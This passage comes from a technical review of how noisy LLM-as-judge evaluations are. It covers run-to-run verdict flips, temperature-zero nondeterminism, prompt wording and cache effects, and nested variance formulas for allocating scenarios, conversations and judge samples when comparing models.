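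where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma$ = 0.60, the chance is 41% for a gap of 0.2 points, 12% for a gap of 1 point and 1% for a gap of 2 points. Real judges see both answers together, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the same amount of noise can produce both stable and unstable verdicts.

Yagubyan's experiment was a stress test in this sense, because it paired answers of similar quality. Its comparison of 14 stable and 15 unstable questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yagubyan sorted the questions by their flip rates. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a more direct test using Jev, a specialised decision model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. A probability above 0.5 counts as a yes. Jev judged a set of chemistry answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once.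 Every verdict that changed had an average probability within 0.1 of the threshold. Jev is not a conventional language-model judge, but its probabilities show which verdicts were near-ties.

Vague tasks also create close cases. Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges were more consistent when they only had to mark whether a summary contradicted its source, with alphas of 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788, in the same order as before. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found omegas of about 0.99 when their small judges had the correct answer in the prompt and marked factual answers right or wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, flip rates were below 5% for knowledge and roleplay and higher for coding, writing and reasoning. Each category had only two to four questions, so those differences may not generalise.

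Missing context has a similar effect. Ayyagari also tested judges on MT-Bench, but split each two-turn conversation into separate items. Every judge was about twice as unstable on second-turn answers, which it saw without the first turn, as on first-turn answers. A rewrite, for example, is hard to assess without the original text. These results are weak evidence about judges that read a complete transcript, where a longer context provides more information but also more passages to weigh against each other.

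### Judges released in 2026

The experiments with the least stable verdicts mostly used older or smaller models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports repeated runs of 17 judges, including several released in 2026, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a collection of difficult answer pairs. The table gives alpha between each judge's runs and, in brackets, the share of runs that differed from the majority verdict.

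| Judge | Release year | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.977 (1.1%) | 0.978 (1.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.958 (2.1%) | 0.974 (1.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0.946 (2.8%) | 0.929 (3.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.932 (3.5%) | 0.933 (3.4%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 0.889 (5.7%) | 0.868 (6.7%) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2025 | 0.992 (0.5%) | 0.979 (1.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.959 (2.5%) | 0.896 (6.1%) |

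The 2026 judges are far more consistent than the three that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested on MT-Bench, but model age can't fully explain the difference. Qwen3-8B had an alpha of 0.992, while the larger Qwen3-32B reached only 0.563 in the earlier experiment. Much of that gap must come from differences in settings, prompts or the choice of pairs. GPT-4o-mini also looks far more consistent here than in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where 13.3% of its verdicts differed from the majority. In that paper, Yagubyan used close pairs, shuffled order and a high temperature, all of which would raise that rate.

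The results for Qwen 3 8B are also a reason not to choose a judge by its consistency. It had the highest alpha on both benchmarks, but its verdict changed on 18.9% of the MT-Bench items and 36.7% of the JudgeBench items when the two answers swapped places. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 3.5% and 2.0%. *Reliability without Validity* calls these "flip rates" as well, although they measure the effect of order, not repetition.

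Other results from 2026 suggest that verdicts may vary more. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language-model judge Luna assessed 82 answer-criterion pairs twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them (86.6%). Claude Opus 4.8's 91.1% agreement across eight runs is a stricter measure because a single different verdict counts as a failure. None of these figures comes from long open-ended conversations, so it remains unclear how consistently the same judges would score a transcript of ten or twenty turns.

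### Why temperature zero does not end the variation

Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at a temperature of 0. The mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Seven of the 29 questions still produced some flips with GPT-4.1-mini, and one had a flip rate of 50%.

At this setting the software always picks the most likely token, so any remaining variation must come from the calculation of the probabilities or from a difference in the prompt. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this affects language models. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch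 can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the judge's explanation then continues from a different token.

Software like that used by Thinking Machines Lab removes this source of variation by fixing the order of the additions. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that, with such software, none of seven common methods for speeding up a model changed any token on 3,380 test items. Two other methods, which store numbers with lower precision, changed 3.9% and 3.4% of the graded answers and more than half of the texts, even with the order of additions fixed. The models in this test answered questions and did not act as judges, but a judge generates its text in the same way. Users of a commercial service usually cannot control the order of additions or the precision.

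Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to such server effects. If the second experiment still shuffled the order of the answers, that could also explain the flips. A judge that always prefers the first answer it sees on a question would have a flip rate of about 50% on that question, even if its calculations were perfectly repeatable. *MÖVE* is cleaner evidence on server effects, because its judge scored one output at a time and its scores still varied at a temperature of 0 with a fixed random seed.

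Lowering the temperature also helps some models more than others. Lau had five judges score answers from a company chatbot ten times at temperatures of 0 and 1, rating relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 0, the variation almost disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Flash and shrank clearly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores became slightly less stable. At a temperature of 1, Gemini gave a few answers an accuracy score of 0 in some runs and 1 in others. Some of the measured variation may come from the scoring software, since Lau found that badly formatted outputs sometimes led to wrong scores.

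*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports much steadier scores from the same judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. In three runs at a temperature of 0, 94% of its alignment ratings of a model's answers did not change, and the intraclass correlation was 0.977. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because ten runs give a judge more chances to change its score than three, and completeness may be a vaguer criterion than alignment. But they show that knowing a judge's model and temperature is not enough to predict its consistency.

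Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning off random sampling reduces accuracy. Their evidence comes from the summary task, where accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average of single runs with sampling. For each judge, the loss was no larger than the standard deviation between its runs with sampling, so it could be due to chance.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

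Repeated runs give the judge the same instructions each time, but the wording of those instructions is partly arbitrary. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning, a slightly different opening and a request to work step by step. Both judges compared ten pairs of answers 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and answer pair, and the flip rate changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points.

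Some of those changes would probably have happened without rewording. If a judge is evenly split on a question, the majority in one set of 20 runs can easily differ from the majority in the next. Yagubyan did not repeat the original prompt as a control, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* compares the effects of changing the judge's prompt with those of an unchanged rerun on Arena-Hard. Asking the judge for only a label changed 28.2 percentage points more outcomes than a rerun did, and lowered the overall score by 4.09 points. Telling it to prioritize accuracy changed 6.7 percentage points more outcomes than a rerun, with little effect on the overall score. Presenting the task as coding assistance changed 3.8 percentage points more. The largest effect came from changing the form of the output, which is a bigger change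 than a paraphrase.

In *AgentJudgeBench*, changing the prompt structure moved the results by more than 5 percentage points for one pairing of a judge and a target model. In further tests, the size of the effect depended on the pairing, and on hard queries its direction did too. A prompt's effect on one judge therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. Repeating the same prompt doesn't measure this uncertainty, because every run uses the same wording.

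### How a cache can hide the variation

Some results may be stable because of a response cache rather than the judge. Many researchers send their requests to model providers through a gateway, which may cache the answer to each prompt to save time and money. If the same prompt arrives again, the gateway returns the stored answer without calling the model.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, encountered this problem in a study with nine judges and three runs of each judgment. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical to the original response, so the estimated run-to-run variation was zero and every judge appeared perfectly consistent. Anand found the cause because the study had recorded each response's identifier. A new call normally produces a new identifier, while a cached copy keeps the old one.

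A complete cache is fairly easy to detect, but a partial one is harder. If a judge would change its verdict on 20% of repeated calls and half of the repeats came from a cache, the measured rate would be 10%. Ayyagari points out that a complete cache would have reduced the variation to exactly zero, so the changes in that study must be real. This does not rule out a partial cache, which would make the true rate higher than the measured one.

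At higher temperatures, two long explanations rarely match exactly, so identical wording suggests that the second came from a cache. At a temperature of 0 they may match without a cache, so the identifiers are a better check. Bypassing the cache is safer still, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did this for the second run of Luna, in which 11 of the 82 verdicts changed.

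## Where the variation in a multi-turn evaluation comes from

The final score of a multi-turn evaluation varies with which scenarios the designers happened to write, which conversations the target model and simulated user produced from them, and how the judge scored the transcripts. Judging a finished transcript again repeats only the last of these steps, so extra judge samples reduce only the judge's share of the variation.

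### The nested variance formula

Suppose an evaluation has $n$ scenarios, $m$ conversations per scenario and $k$ judge samples per conversation, all from one judge with one prompt. Statisticians call this design nested, because every judge sample belongs to one conversation and every conversation belongs to one scenario. A single score is then the sum of four parts:

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ij\ell}$$

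Here $\mu$ is the target model's average over all scenarios of this kind, and $a_i$ is how far the model's usual result on scenario $i$ is above or below $\mu$. The term $b_{ij}$ is how far conversation $j$ is above or below that usual result, and $e_{ij\ell}$ is the judge's random error on one call. The last three terms average zero and vary independently. Their variances are the scenario variance $S$, the conversation variance $C$ and the judge variance $J$.

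The benchmark score is the mean of all $nmk$ scores. It averages over $n$ scenarios, $nm$ conversations and $nmk$ judge errors. As in the standard-error formula, averaging divides each variance by the number of independent values, and the variances of independent parts add up, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{S}{n} + \frac{C}{nm} + \frac{J}{nmk}$$

The number of judge samples, $k$, appears only in the last term. Judging one transcript a thousand times would give a very precise score for that conversation but no information about the other conversations the model might have had. Adding conversations reduces the last two terms, and adding scenarios reduces all three.

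*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three terms and a fourth for the choice of judge model. The formula above omits the fourth term because the judge stays the same throughout, but that term can be large. For scores of three-turn emotional-support conversations, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports noise of 0.095 between two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 1.439 between different judge models.

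$S/n$ counts as uncertainty when the goal is to estimate how the model will score across the situations it will face, and the scenarios are a sample of them. It does not contribute to how much the score would change in a rerun on the same scenarios, because the easy and hard cases would be the same.

### How one early reply changes the whole conversation

In a single-answer test, the conversation variance is the variation between answers to the same prompt. Small differences can grow in a longer conversation because each reply becomes part of the context for later ones.

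Suppose a user asks for help with planning a house move and forgets to mention the date. In 80% of conversations the assistant asks for the date in its first reply, and the conversation earns an 8. In the other 20% it assumes a date, builds the plan on it, and earns a 4. If a share $p$ of conversations goes well and the two outcomes are $d$ points apart,

$$C = p(1-p)d^2$$

which is 0.8 × 0.2 × 16 = 2.56 here, a standard deviation of 1.6 points. This variation would remain even if the judge gave every transcript exactly the same score each time.

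There is some evidence that models really do become less dependable over several turns. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse, on average, when given instructions over several turns instead of all at once, mainly because they became less reliable. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the average score on general tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points across three trials, and the average on multi-turn tasks varied more. The randomness of the simulated user is a plausible reason, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because an average also varies more when it covers fewer tasks.

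### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A target model's scores have $S$ = 1.0, $C$ = 0.8 and $J$ = 0.36, and the benchmark starts with 50 scenarios.

| Design | Conversations | Judge samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, $m$ = 1, $k$ = 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.208 |
| 50 scenarios, $m$ = 1, $k$ = 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.192 |
| 50 scenarios, $m$ = 4, $k$ = 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.161 |
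| 200 scenarios, $m$ = 1, $k$ = 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.104 |

Ten judgments per transcript lower the standard error by only 8%, and no number of judgments could bring it below 0.190. Four conversations per scenario, 200 in total, lower it by 23%. Starting each of the 200 conversations from a different scenario instead lowers it by 50%.

For a rerun on the same 50 scenarios, the first term drops out. With one conversation and one judgment per scenario, the standard error is √(1.16/50), or 0.152. Ten judgments per transcript would reduce it to 0.129.

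### Dividing a budget between conversations and judgments

The table ignores cost, and a conversation usually costs more than a judgment because it takes many calls to two models. Let $c_{\text{conv}}$ be the cost of producing a conversation and $c_{\text{judge}}$ the cost of one judge sample. With a fixed set of scenarios, each conversation costs $c_{\text{conv}} + k\,c_{\text{judge}}$ in total and contributes a variance of $C + J/k$. For a given budget, the reducible part of the variance is proportional to the product of the two:

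$$\left(C + \frac{J}{k}\right)\left(c_{\text{conv}} + k\,c_{\text{judge}}\right) = C\,c_{\text{conv}} + J\,c_{\text{judge}} + k\,C\,c_{\text{judge}} + \frac{J\,c_{\text{conv}}}{k}$$

The first two terms on the right do not depend on $k$. The third grows with $k$ and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{J}{C} \times \frac{c_{\text{conv}}}{c_{\text{judge}}}}$$

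If a conversation costs as much as ten judgments, the best number of judge samples per conversation in the invented example is √(0.45 × 10), or about 2. The exact choice matters little near this value. For the same budget, the reducible variance would be 2% higher with three samples than with two, 9% higher with one, and 42% higher with ten.

At real costs, the best number of judgments per conversation can be even lower. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) reports token use for SimpleAudit, a safety-audit tool with a simulated user and a judge. The target model used about 48% of the tokens, the simulated user 34% and the judge 18%, so a conversation took about 4.6 times as many tokens as its judgment. With the variances from the example, the best $k$ would be 1.4, so one or two judge samples would be enough. Token counts are only a rough guide to price, though, because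 the three models may have different prices per token.

A similar calculation gives the best number of conversations per scenario. If new scenarios cost nothing, it is always one. For a fixed total of $N = nm$ conversations, the variance of the score is $(mS + C + J/k)/N$, which rises with $m$. Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and recommend repeated conversations only once the supply of scenarios has run out. If writing a scenario has a cost, the best number is

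$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{S} \times \frac{\text{cost of a scenario}}{\text{cost of a conversation}}}$$

For example, if an expert-written scenario costs as much as ten conversations and $C/S$ = 0.8, it would be worth running about three conversations per scenario.

The number of judge calls need not be the same for every transcript either. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) argues that equal allocation wastes calls on easy items when some items get much noisier scores than others. For an average over transcripts, the ideal number of calls is proportional to the standard deviation of each transcript's scores. Suppose that standard deviation is 0.2 for half of the transcripts and 1.0 for the rest. Three calls per transcript give an average judge variance of 0.17 per transcript, while one call for each transcript in the first half and five for each in the second give 0.12 with the same total number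 of calls. The evaluator first has to find out which transcripts get noisier scores, and the reduction still applies only to the judge's part of the variance.

### How to estimate the three variances

An evaluation can estimate all three variances only if it runs multiple conversations per scenario and samples the judge multiple times per conversation. With one judge sample per conversation, it cannot separate $C$ from $J$, and with one conversation per scenario, as in ImpactBench, it cannot separate $S$ from $C$.

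The calculation starts with $J$, which is estimated by the variance among judge samples of the same transcript, averaged over all transcripts. The variance among the average scores of conversations from the same scenario estimates $C + J/k$, so subtracting $J/k$ leaves an estimate of $C$. The variance among the scenario averages estimates $S + C/m + J/(mk)$, so subtracting the second variance divided by $m$ leaves an estimate of $S$. In the invented example with four conversations per scenario and two judgments each, the three variances would be about 0.36, 0.98 and 1.245. Subtracting 0.36/2 from the second gives $C = 0.8$, and subtracting 0.98/4 from the third gives $S = 1.0$.

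Each estimate contains chance error, so the subtraction can give a negative number. Researchers usually report this as zero, which means only that the variance was too small to detect.

This approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it to language-model judges by first estimating the variances in a study and then using them to compare possible designs. In Kishore's example, which uses simulated scores of 120 short written requests, increasing the number of runs from one to five raised the reliability of a single judge with a single prompt only from 0.74 to 0.78. Kishore chose the variances, so this result illustrates the method and is not evidence about real judges.

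The example also shows that an estimate from a few cases can be very imprecise. The variance between the 120 responses was 1.089, with a 95% interval from 0.845 to 1.456. The variance between the three judge models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A pilot for a conversation benchmark should therefore cover many scenarios, even if it includes only two conversations per scenario and two judgments per transcript.

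### EVA-Bench

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of all three parts in full conversations. It tested voice agents, which are programs that handle phone calls, on 213 scenarios from airline customer service, IT support and human resources in healthcare. A simulated caller with a fixed goal and a decision tree for its choices spoke to each agent. For four of the agents, Bogavelli and colleagues ran five conversations per scenario and judged each one three times. This produced 1,065 conversations per agent, with 3,195 judge samples for each quality.

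They then divided the variance in each agent's scores among scenarios, conversations and judge samples. The table gives the range across the four agents.

| Quality | Scenario | Conversation | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Moving the call towards a solution | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Faithfulness to policies and facts | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Accuracy of the spoken audio | 0–21% | 69–80% | 10–28% |
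| Task completion (no judge) | 33–47% | 53–67% | – |

The conversation was nearly always the largest source of variation. The only exception among the judged qualities was the faithfulness of GPT-Realtime-1.5, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% of the variation and conversations for 40.4%.

Ordinary software scores task completion by checking whether the customer database ends up in the correct state, so no judge is involved. More than half of the variance in task completion still came from differences between conversations with the same scenario. An agent could rebook a flight correctly in one call and get it wrong in the next.

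Some of this variation may come from the simulated caller. Bogavelli and colleagues replaced 12% of trials before scoring because automatic checks found that the caller had departed from its instructions or misspoken. Without these checks, the caller's mistakes would have added to the conversation variance and looked like inconsistency in the agent.

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live's scores for moving the call forward had a total variance of 0.1186 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one conversation per scenario and one judgment per conversation, the formula gives a standard error of 0.024 over 213 scenarios. Three judgments per conversation lower it to 0.022, and three conversations per scenario with one judgment each lower it to 0.016. For this quality and for faithfulness, the ratio $J/C$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.62 across the four agents. If a conversation cost ten times as much as a judgment, the best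 number of judgments per conversation would be between 1.5 and 2.5.

Bogavelli and colleagues also tested whether scores varied more between conversations than between judge samples. For each scenario, they calculated the standard deviation across the three judge samples and across the five conversations. They then randomly flipped the sign of each scenario's difference between the two standard deviations, 10,000 times, to see how large an average difference chance would produce. For faithfulness and for moving the call forward, the actual difference was larger than chance could plausibly explain for every agent in every domain (p < 0.0001). The difference was smaller for conciseness, and in the closest case the two standard deviations were 0.049 and 0.040.

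These average standard deviations make the judge look more consistent than the variances do. In Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live's airline calls, the scores for moving the call forward had an average standard deviation of 0.054 between judge samples and 0.226 between conversations, a ratio of about four. The variances for the same agent across all three domains correspond to standard deviations of 0.166 and 0.258, a ratio of 1.6. The ratios probably differ because most transcripts got the same score all three times while a few changed a lot. The many standard deviations of zero pull the average down, but the few large ones still add noise to the benchmark score. The planning formulas therefore need variances rather than average standard deviations.

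### Two-turn and ten-turn conversations

The results from *CyclicJudge* look different at first. Zhu and colleagues evaluated five models on MT-Bench, with ten conversations for each of the 80 two-turn questions. They also ran five conversations for each of 50 scenarios from MindEval, a mental health support benchmark in which each conversation is a ten-turn session with a simulated patient. The five models also served as the judges.

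| Target model | MT-Bench: scenario | MT-Bench: conversation | MindEval: scenario | MindEval: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.034 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10 and MindEval scores from 1 to 5, so the ratio of conversation variance to scenario variance is comparable across the two benchmarks, but the raw variances are not. On MT-Bench, the conversation variance was at most 27% of the scenario variance. On MindEval, it exceeded the scenario variance for four of the five models.

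In absolute terms, however, the MindEval conversations differed very little. The remaining variance, which combines judge noise with disagreements between judges about particular sessions, was larger than the conversation variance for every model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that random differences between single replies average out over ten turns. That explanation works if the turns vary more or less independently and the judge weighs them all, but not for a phone call in which one wrong booking decides the outcome. In EVA-Bench, a single severe lapse is enough for the lowest rating for moving the call forward. The size of $C$ therefore depends on the task and the scoring rule as well as the number of turns.

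The stronger models also tended to have less conversation variance on both benchmarks, so an estimate from an older model may not apply to a newer one. Newer models are not always consistent, though. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses a fixed group of judges, variation between responses was 1.6 times as large as variation between judge runs for Claude, 2.0 times for Gemini and 3.1 times for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The paper recommends spending extra money on more responses rather than more judge runs.

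### What a rerun repeats

Papers often report how much a score varied over several "runs", but a run can mean either judging the same transcripts again or generating new conversations and judging those. The reported variation includes the conversation variance only in the second case.

Gautam and colleagues used ten runs to test whether SimpleAudit's scores are stable. In each run, they generated and judged a new conversation for every scenario. They judged existing transcripts again only to compare judges. The variation between runs therefore reflects $C + J$, and the ten runs alone cannot separate the two.

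The stability test used eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters served as both the simulated user and the judge, and the targets were smaller Qwen3.5 models. The judge rated severity on five levels, which SimpleAudit converts to a scale from 0 to 100. Gautam and colleagues drew subsets of each scenario's ten runs and measured how far the subset averages typically were from the ten-run average. For models with normal safety training, this distance fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. The researchers concluded that a scenario's score is stable to within roughly one point after ten runs.

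That conclusion is too optimistic, because the subsets come from the same ten runs that define the reference. An average of nine of the ten runs has to be close to the average of all ten, however noisy the runs are. If each run has a variance of $V$, the average of $q$ runs out of $R$ differs from the full average with a variance of

$$\frac{V}{q}\left(1 - \frac{q}{R}\right)$$

whereas its variance around the true long-run average is $V/q$. The first formula predicts a fall from 8.3 to 0.9 points, exactly as reported. Correcting for the overlap gives a typical error of about 8.7 points for one run and 2.8 points for the average of ten.

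The average over all eight scenarios is more precise. If the scenarios vary independently, its typical error after ten runs is about 1 point, so the overall score is roughly as stable as Gautam and colleagues say. The score for a single scenario is less stable. In a separate comparison with 36 scenarios and five-turn conversations, the overall score of Borealis-27B, a Norwegian model, had a standard deviation of 5.0 points across ten runs, so the standard error of its ten-run average is 1.6 points.

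EVA-Bench's analysis of how many trials are enough has the same problem. For task completion, Bogavelli and colleagues report that the 95% interval narrows from 0.085 with one trial per scenario to 0.034 with three, and to zero with five, because those five trials define the reference. After the same correction, the widths are about 0.095 with one trial, 0.055 with three and 0.042 with five. The agents differed by 0.1 to 0.6 on the main scores, so three trials were still enough to separate most of them.

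A rerun can also repeat steps that an evaluator may not think of as random, such as writing the grading criteria. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete reruns of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that call software tools. In each run, a language model wrote new grading criteria for every task before GPT-4.1-mini judged the result. The overall score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. The scores varied about as much as if chance had decided each task independently with a 69.4% probability of success, the average score here, which would give a standard deviation of 4.7 points. These reruns don't show how much of the variation came from the agent, the criteria or the judge. Separating the judge's share would require scoring the same agent records repeatedly, with and without new criteria.

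Rerunning an evaluation does not reveal the effect of a choice that stays the same in every run, such as the model that plays the user in SimpleAudit. When Gautam and colleagues varied the target, the simulated user and the judge, the target model explained the most variation in scores, but the choice of simulated user also had a clear effect. Stronger simulated users pushed the targets harder and lowered their scores. With GPT-5 as the user, the safety-trained targets all scored so low that the differences between them nearly disappeared. Ten runs with GPT-5 as the user might therefore agree closely with one another but differ from ten runs with a weaker model.

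### Combining scores from separate turns

Some judges score every turn, and the evaluation then has to combine these scores into one. Averaging them reduces the judge's random error, but by less than the number of turns suggests if the errors are related. Suppose each of $T$ turn scores has a judge variance of $J$, and the errors on any two turns have a correlation of $r$. The sum of the scores has a variance of $TJ + T(T-1)rJ$, and dividing by $T^2$ gives the variance of their average:

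$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{J\,(1 + (T-1)r)}{T}$$

With $J$ = 0.36 and ten turns, judge error contributes a variance of 0.036 to the mean score if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of $r$ = 0.3 between turns, the variance is 0.133, so ten turns reduce it only as much as 2.7 independent turns would. As the conversation gets longer, the variance approaches $rJ$ rather than zero.

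How the judge produces the scores affects the correlation. EVA-Bench's judge rates the conciseness of every turn in a single response, so if it starts out strict, it may stay strict throughout. Judging each turn in a separate call avoids this but uses more tokens, because each call has to include the conversation so far.

Scores averaged over turns, such as conciseness, can be very steady. With one trial per scenario, EVA-Bench's reported 95% interval was 0.020 wide for conciseness, compared with 0.070 for faithfulness and 0.077 for moving the call forward, which the judge rates for the conversation as a whole. But conciseness scores also differed much less between conversations. Their total variance was about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 for moving the call forward, and the judge accounted for a larger share of the variance in conciseness. A narrow interval is useful only if it is narrow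 compared with the differences the evaluation is meant to detect.

For safety, the worst turn may matter more than the average, since nine harmless replies do not make up for a dangerous one. But the worst of ten scores is likely to be too harsh because of judge error. Suppose that higher scores mean more harm, all ten turns are equally good, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest score will then be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, or 0.9 points if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The bias is smaller if one turn is clearly worse than the rest, because that turn will usually get the highest score even without the error.

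The bias from picking the worst turn grows with the length of the conversation, from 1.2 standard deviations for five turns to 1.9 for twenty. An assistant that needs more turns would therefore look more harmful even if every reply were equally safe. Repeated judgments reduce this bias only if the evaluator averages each turn's scores before picking the worst turn. With four judge samples per turn, this halves the bias in the example to about 0.46 points. Picking the worst turn in each run and then averaging leaves the bias at the full 0.9 points.

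Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in about 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations and 33% of harmless twenty-turn conversations.

A rule that requires success in every repeated conversation is just as sensitive. EVA-Bench reports the share of scenarios an agent passes in at least one of five trials and the share it passes in all five. Across 12 agents, the median gap between the two on the accuracy score was 44 percentage points. Much of this gap must reflect real inconsistency, since task completion is part of the score and needs no judge. But a judge that wrongly failed 5% of good conversations would widen the gap, because an agent that always succeeded would pass all five trials in only 77% of scenarios.

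## How noise affects comparisons between models

Suppose one model scores 7.4 on MT-Bench and another scores 7.2. Whether the 0.2-point gap is real depends on how much it would change with other questions, another judge or another run. The most detailed measurements so far suggest that, with one judge and all 80 questions, the gap would have to be about 1 point before chance became an unlikely explanation.

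### Testing both models on the same scenarios

If two models face different scenarios, one may score higher only because its scenarios were easier. The variances of the two averages then add, so if each average has a standard error of 0.22 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.22² + 0.22²), or 0.31 points. Giving both models the same scenarios removes the effect of shared scenario difficulty from that difference.

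For example, suppose model A scores 9, 8, 7, 4 and 3 on five scenarios, and model B scores 8, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on the same five. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the gap of 0.6 points would have a standard error of 1.64. But the differences on the individual scenarios are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, and their average has a standard error of only 0.24. In general, for $n$ shared scenarios,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A} - \bar{B}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)}{n}$$

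The covariance between two models' scores is large when the same scenarios are hard for both models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, since it needs no extra data.

Pairing does not remove the luck in each answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that software grades without a judge. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, a gap must be 11 percentage points to be convincing without pairing and 8 points with it. If the evaluator also averages many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

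Repeating conversations therefore improves a comparison between models more than it improves an estimate of one model's score. In the invented example with 50 scenarios, running four conversations per scenario instead of one lowered the standard error of one model's score by 23%. If two such models' usual scores on the scenarios have a correlation of 0.8, the same change lowers the standard error of the difference between them by 40%. Using four times as many scenarios instead lowers it more, by 50%.

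The benefit of pairing can be small in long conversations. After Bogavelli and colleagues subtracted each voice agent's average from its scores, the scenarios explained 31% of the remaining variance in task completion and close to none in several other measures, including turn-taking. Even at 31%, pairing would lower the standard error of the gap between two agents' average scores by only about 17%.

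### The minimum detectable difference and statistical power

The minimum detectable difference (MDD) is the smallest gap between two target models that an evaluation can distinguish from noise. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if two equally good models would show a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors.

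A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. The chance of detecting a true gap is called the statistical power of the evaluation. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors. Some published minimum detectable differences (MDDs) are calculated for 80% power and others from the significance threshold alone, so the same evaluation can have two MDDs that differ by a factor of 1.43.

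Reliably detecting a small gap between models takes a lot of data. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions about question difficulty, an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions to detect a gap of 3 percentage points with 80% power. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) applies the same reasoning to pairwise judging with 144 prompts. With 80% power, this design could detect only improvements of about 13 percentage points or more. A real improvement of 5 points had only a 15 to 18% chance of reaching significance.

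### Anand's measurements

Anand extended these calculations to pointwise scores from language-model judges. The study covered 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored the systems' responses from 0 to 5, making each judgment three times. The test items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 (a set of 805 single instructions) and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems differed widely on it.

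If $n_i$ is the number of items, $n_j$ the number of judges and $n_r$ the number of runs, the error variance of one system's score and the resulting MDD are

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_j n_r}\right), \qquad \text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$$

The factor of 2 is there because both systems contribute error to the gap. The general difficulty of an item and the general strictness of a judge do not appear, because they affect both systems equally and cancel. What remains is the following:

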